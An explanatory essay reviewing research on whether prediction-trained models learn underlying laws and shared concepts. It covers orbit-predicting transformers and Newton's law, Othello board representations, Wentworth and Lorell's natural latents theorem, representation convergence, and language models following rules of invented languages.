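Orbits are a useful test case because we know the law behind them. Kepler described each planet's path as an ellipse, and Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on mass and distance. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits would also learn this force law. They trained one with 109 million weights on simulated orbits from ten million solar systems. On new systems, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

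They trained the model a little further on many small datasets and examined how it extrapolated, rather than looking for Newton's variables in its activations. If the model organised orbits by mass, relative position and velocity, it should extrapolate similarly for systems with similar values of those variables. But it often gave similar answers for very different systems and different answers for very similar ones.

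They also trained it to predict the gravitational force itself. Given 1% of the true values for our own solar system, it predicted the rest badly. For a larger set of simulated systems, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit the model's predictions. Five samples produced five formulas, none of them Newton's

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

One formula was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on the distance $r$. A simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was feasible.

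Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had rules of thumb instead of one law. Its poor extrapolation is good evidence that it had no readily usable version of Newton's law. The five formulas are weaker evidence that it had several laws, because all the predictions came from the same further-trained model, and a formula search can easily fit noise when the predictions are poor.

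In a smaller test, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received the coordinates of orbits and the force at 10 of 450 points. Most of their predictions for the other points were poor. But the prompt called the forces only "outcomes", so the models had to guess what the numbers were. Newer models have since replaced all three.

### The same objective, two sets of variables

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had encoded the data. They had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the model had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the trained token vectors with an $R^2$ of 0.86, which leaves too much error to calculate distances reliably.

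Liu and colleagues used the coordinates directly and added noise to the earlier positions during training to make the model robust to its own errors. They then varied how many positions the model could use. The table gives the approximate $R^2$ of linear probes for two sets of variables.

| Positions available | Gravitational force | Shape and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
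| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

A little mechanics explains the difference. If $r_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$, and the time step $\Delta t$ is short, then

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a_t\,(\Delta t)^2,$$

where $a_t$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A model with two positions has the first two terms already but must work out the third, which is proportional to the force. A model with a hundred positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

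Both models had the same objective, but the variables that stood out most clearly depended on how much of the past each model could use. The model with the longer context also predicted better, so a lower loss went with a less accurate representation of the force. Good orbit predictions therefore don't show whether a model works more like Kepler or like Newton. Liu and colleagues relied on probes and didn't intervene on the activations, so they haven't shown that either model uses these variables. An $R^2$ of 0.9 is also still high, and each model may contain a rough version of both sets of variables.

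### What next-token prediction rewards

Vafa and colleagues also studied Othello, a board game in which players place and flip pieces. They trained several kinds of network on lists of moves, and each network's top prediction was a legal move about 90% of the time. When they then trained one of the networks to reconstruct the board, it often misplaced pieces, but the board it produced frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. In a broader test, all the networks tended to treat different boards more alike when the boards allowed the same legal moves.

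The objective directly rewards grouping boards by their legal moves, because the next token depends on which moves are legal. Two boards with the same legal moves may lead to different games later, so a perfect predictor must eventually distinguish them. But a transformer doesn't need to carry a full belief state at every step. It can distinguish the boards later, because attention gives it access to the earlier moves.

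The networks had learned more about the board than these results suggest. When Vafa and colleagues trained the transformer to identify which player had more pieces, it reached 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for the same architecture without earlier training on games. It had either already learned much of the relevant information or learned something that made that information easy to extract.

### When must two observers share a variable?

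Although prediction alone doesn't single out one set of variables, some variables may be hard to avoid. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which one observer's variable must be a function of another's. Suppose that Alice and Bob both predict two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and each explains them with a latent variable, $\Lambda_A$ or $\Lambda_B$. They need to agree on the predictions, so both assign the same probability to every combination of $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each latent must also satisfy *mediation*, which means that it accounts for everything the observations have in common:

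$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

The remaining condition is *redundancy*, in a different sense from Shannon's. Alice's latent is redundant if either observation alone is enough to determine it:

$$H(\Lambda_A \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda_A \mid X_2) = 0.$$

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it satisfies both mediation and redundancy. They prove that Alice can be certain her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

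The proof starts from the fact that the two observations are independent given $\Lambda_B$. Alice can calculate $\Lambda_A$ from either of them, so $\Lambda_A$ must be independent of itself given $\Lambda_B$, which is possible only if $\Lambda_B$ determines its value. Conversely, Bob can use $X_1$ itself as his latent, because knowing $X_1$ accounts for whatever it shares with $X_2$. Alice's latent can then be a function of his only if $X_1$ determines it, and the same argument applies to $X_2$.

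Temperature is the standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, two well-separated regions each contain so many molecules that measuring either one gives the temperature very precisely. Once we know the temperature, learning the exact state of one region gives us almost no further information about the other. Any latent variable that explains what the regions have in common must therefore determine the temperature, at least approximately, whatever name or units an observer uses.

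The theorem also allows for small errors. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin of unknown bias and two batches of a thousand flips. The same side is usually more common in both batches, so knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about which side was more common in the first. The theorem then implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the more common side.

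Text rarely meets these conditions fully. Either half of a Spanish novel is enough to tell that the novel is in Spanish, so the novel's language satisfies redundancy in Wentworth and Lorell's sense. But it doesn't satisfy mediation, because the halves also share characters and a plot. Part of the argument still applies, because any latent that accounts for everything the halves share must determine the language. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents don't always exist.

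### From a shared variable to a shared concept

Even when a natural latent exists, the theorem doesn't guarantee that Bob has abstracted anything. If he memorises $X_1$ word for word, Alice's latent is still a function of his. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that systems with limited bandwidth will often represent natural latents, since these are the smallest variables that satisfy mediation. This is plausible, but it isn't part of the theorem. No one has shown that a language model's activations meet the conditions, either.

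Whether different networks learn the same variables is an empirical question. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that they increasingly do, even when trained on different kinds of data, because they are all approaching the same statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. Wentworth and Lorell cite it, and the success of methods that merge separately trained networks, to support the claim that networks converge.

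*Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's earlier research, describes the evidence as mixed. Image networks often develop similar circuits, and language models of different sizes contain attention heads that continue repeated sequences. However, some features appear in only one network, and different training runs of BERT generalised differently. In one study, small networks with the same architecture learned different representations for an algebraic task, even when they received the data in the same order.

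When networks do agree, they may be converging on reality or on what their training material has in common. They usually train on photographs, text and code that people made, often with similar architectures. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten, 2025) argues that a vocabulary is a stock of ready-made abstractions that people have built up together. For example, people who lack number words struggle to represent exact quantities, even in a society that uses numbers, while a learner who has the words can acquire the concept along with the rest of the language.

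If this is right, we have good reason to expect human concepts in language models but little reason to expect them in every intelligent system. Distinguishing seven from eight would be useful for a model trained on English because English writers make that distinction. Lupyan and colleagues go further and claim that learning to predict text leads a sufficiently powerful network to reconstruct the structure that produced the text. The results on orbits suggest caution, because a network can predict very well with variables that differ from those of the simulation. Lupyan and colleagues propose comparing networks trained with and without language as the direct test, and they predict that those trained without it would do poorly at analogies and at reasoning about other minds.

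### What can behaviour reveal?

A well-chosen task can rule out some explanations, but it can't identify the variables a model uses. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) looked for tasks in which familiar word patterns would lead to the wrong answer. They described the rules of invented languages in plain English, without examples, and asked models to write in those languages. Some rules tested whether a model could distinguish what the prompt merely mentioned from what the model had to use. Others required it to ignore similarities of meaning, or to translate sentences into a form that looked nothing like English.

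Zimmerman and colleagues tested GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama model without instruction training, and Qwen with and without written-out reasoning. Each produced 50 outputs per rule, and most rules came in three wordings so that the results wouldn't depend on a single phrasing. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and for most rules, most models did. Some translations matched the answer key exactly. They conclude that superficial statistics, such as which words tend to occur together, can't be the whole explanation.

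That conclusion seems right for the simplest statistics. A table of common word sequences can't apply a rule it has never encountered to sentences in an invented language. But a model could have learned more elaborate surface patterns. The web contains grammar exercises, ciphers and descriptions of invented languages, which could have taught it templates for turning such instructions into answers. An answer that is very unlikely in ordinary English may be likely after a prompt that describes the rule. Zimmerman and colleagues accept that there is no sharp line between patterns and abstractions, and that plausible output doesn't reveal the process behind it. They claim only that the model has some abstraction based on meaning, and don't claim to identify it.

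The results also don't isolate the effect of next-token prediction, since some of the models had further training to follow instructions or to reason. The Llama model is the most relevant because it lacked that training, and it moved less in the direction the rules required.

Even when models followed the rules, familiar patterns still influenced what they wrote. We would expect this from the training objective, which rewards a model for giving high probability to text like its training data. A model may therefore represent a rule but fail to apply it when the correct answer is unusual, because it gives more familiar continuations a higher probability. But the difficulty of the task could cause the same errors. A fair test would keep the rule fixed and vary only how common the correct answer is.
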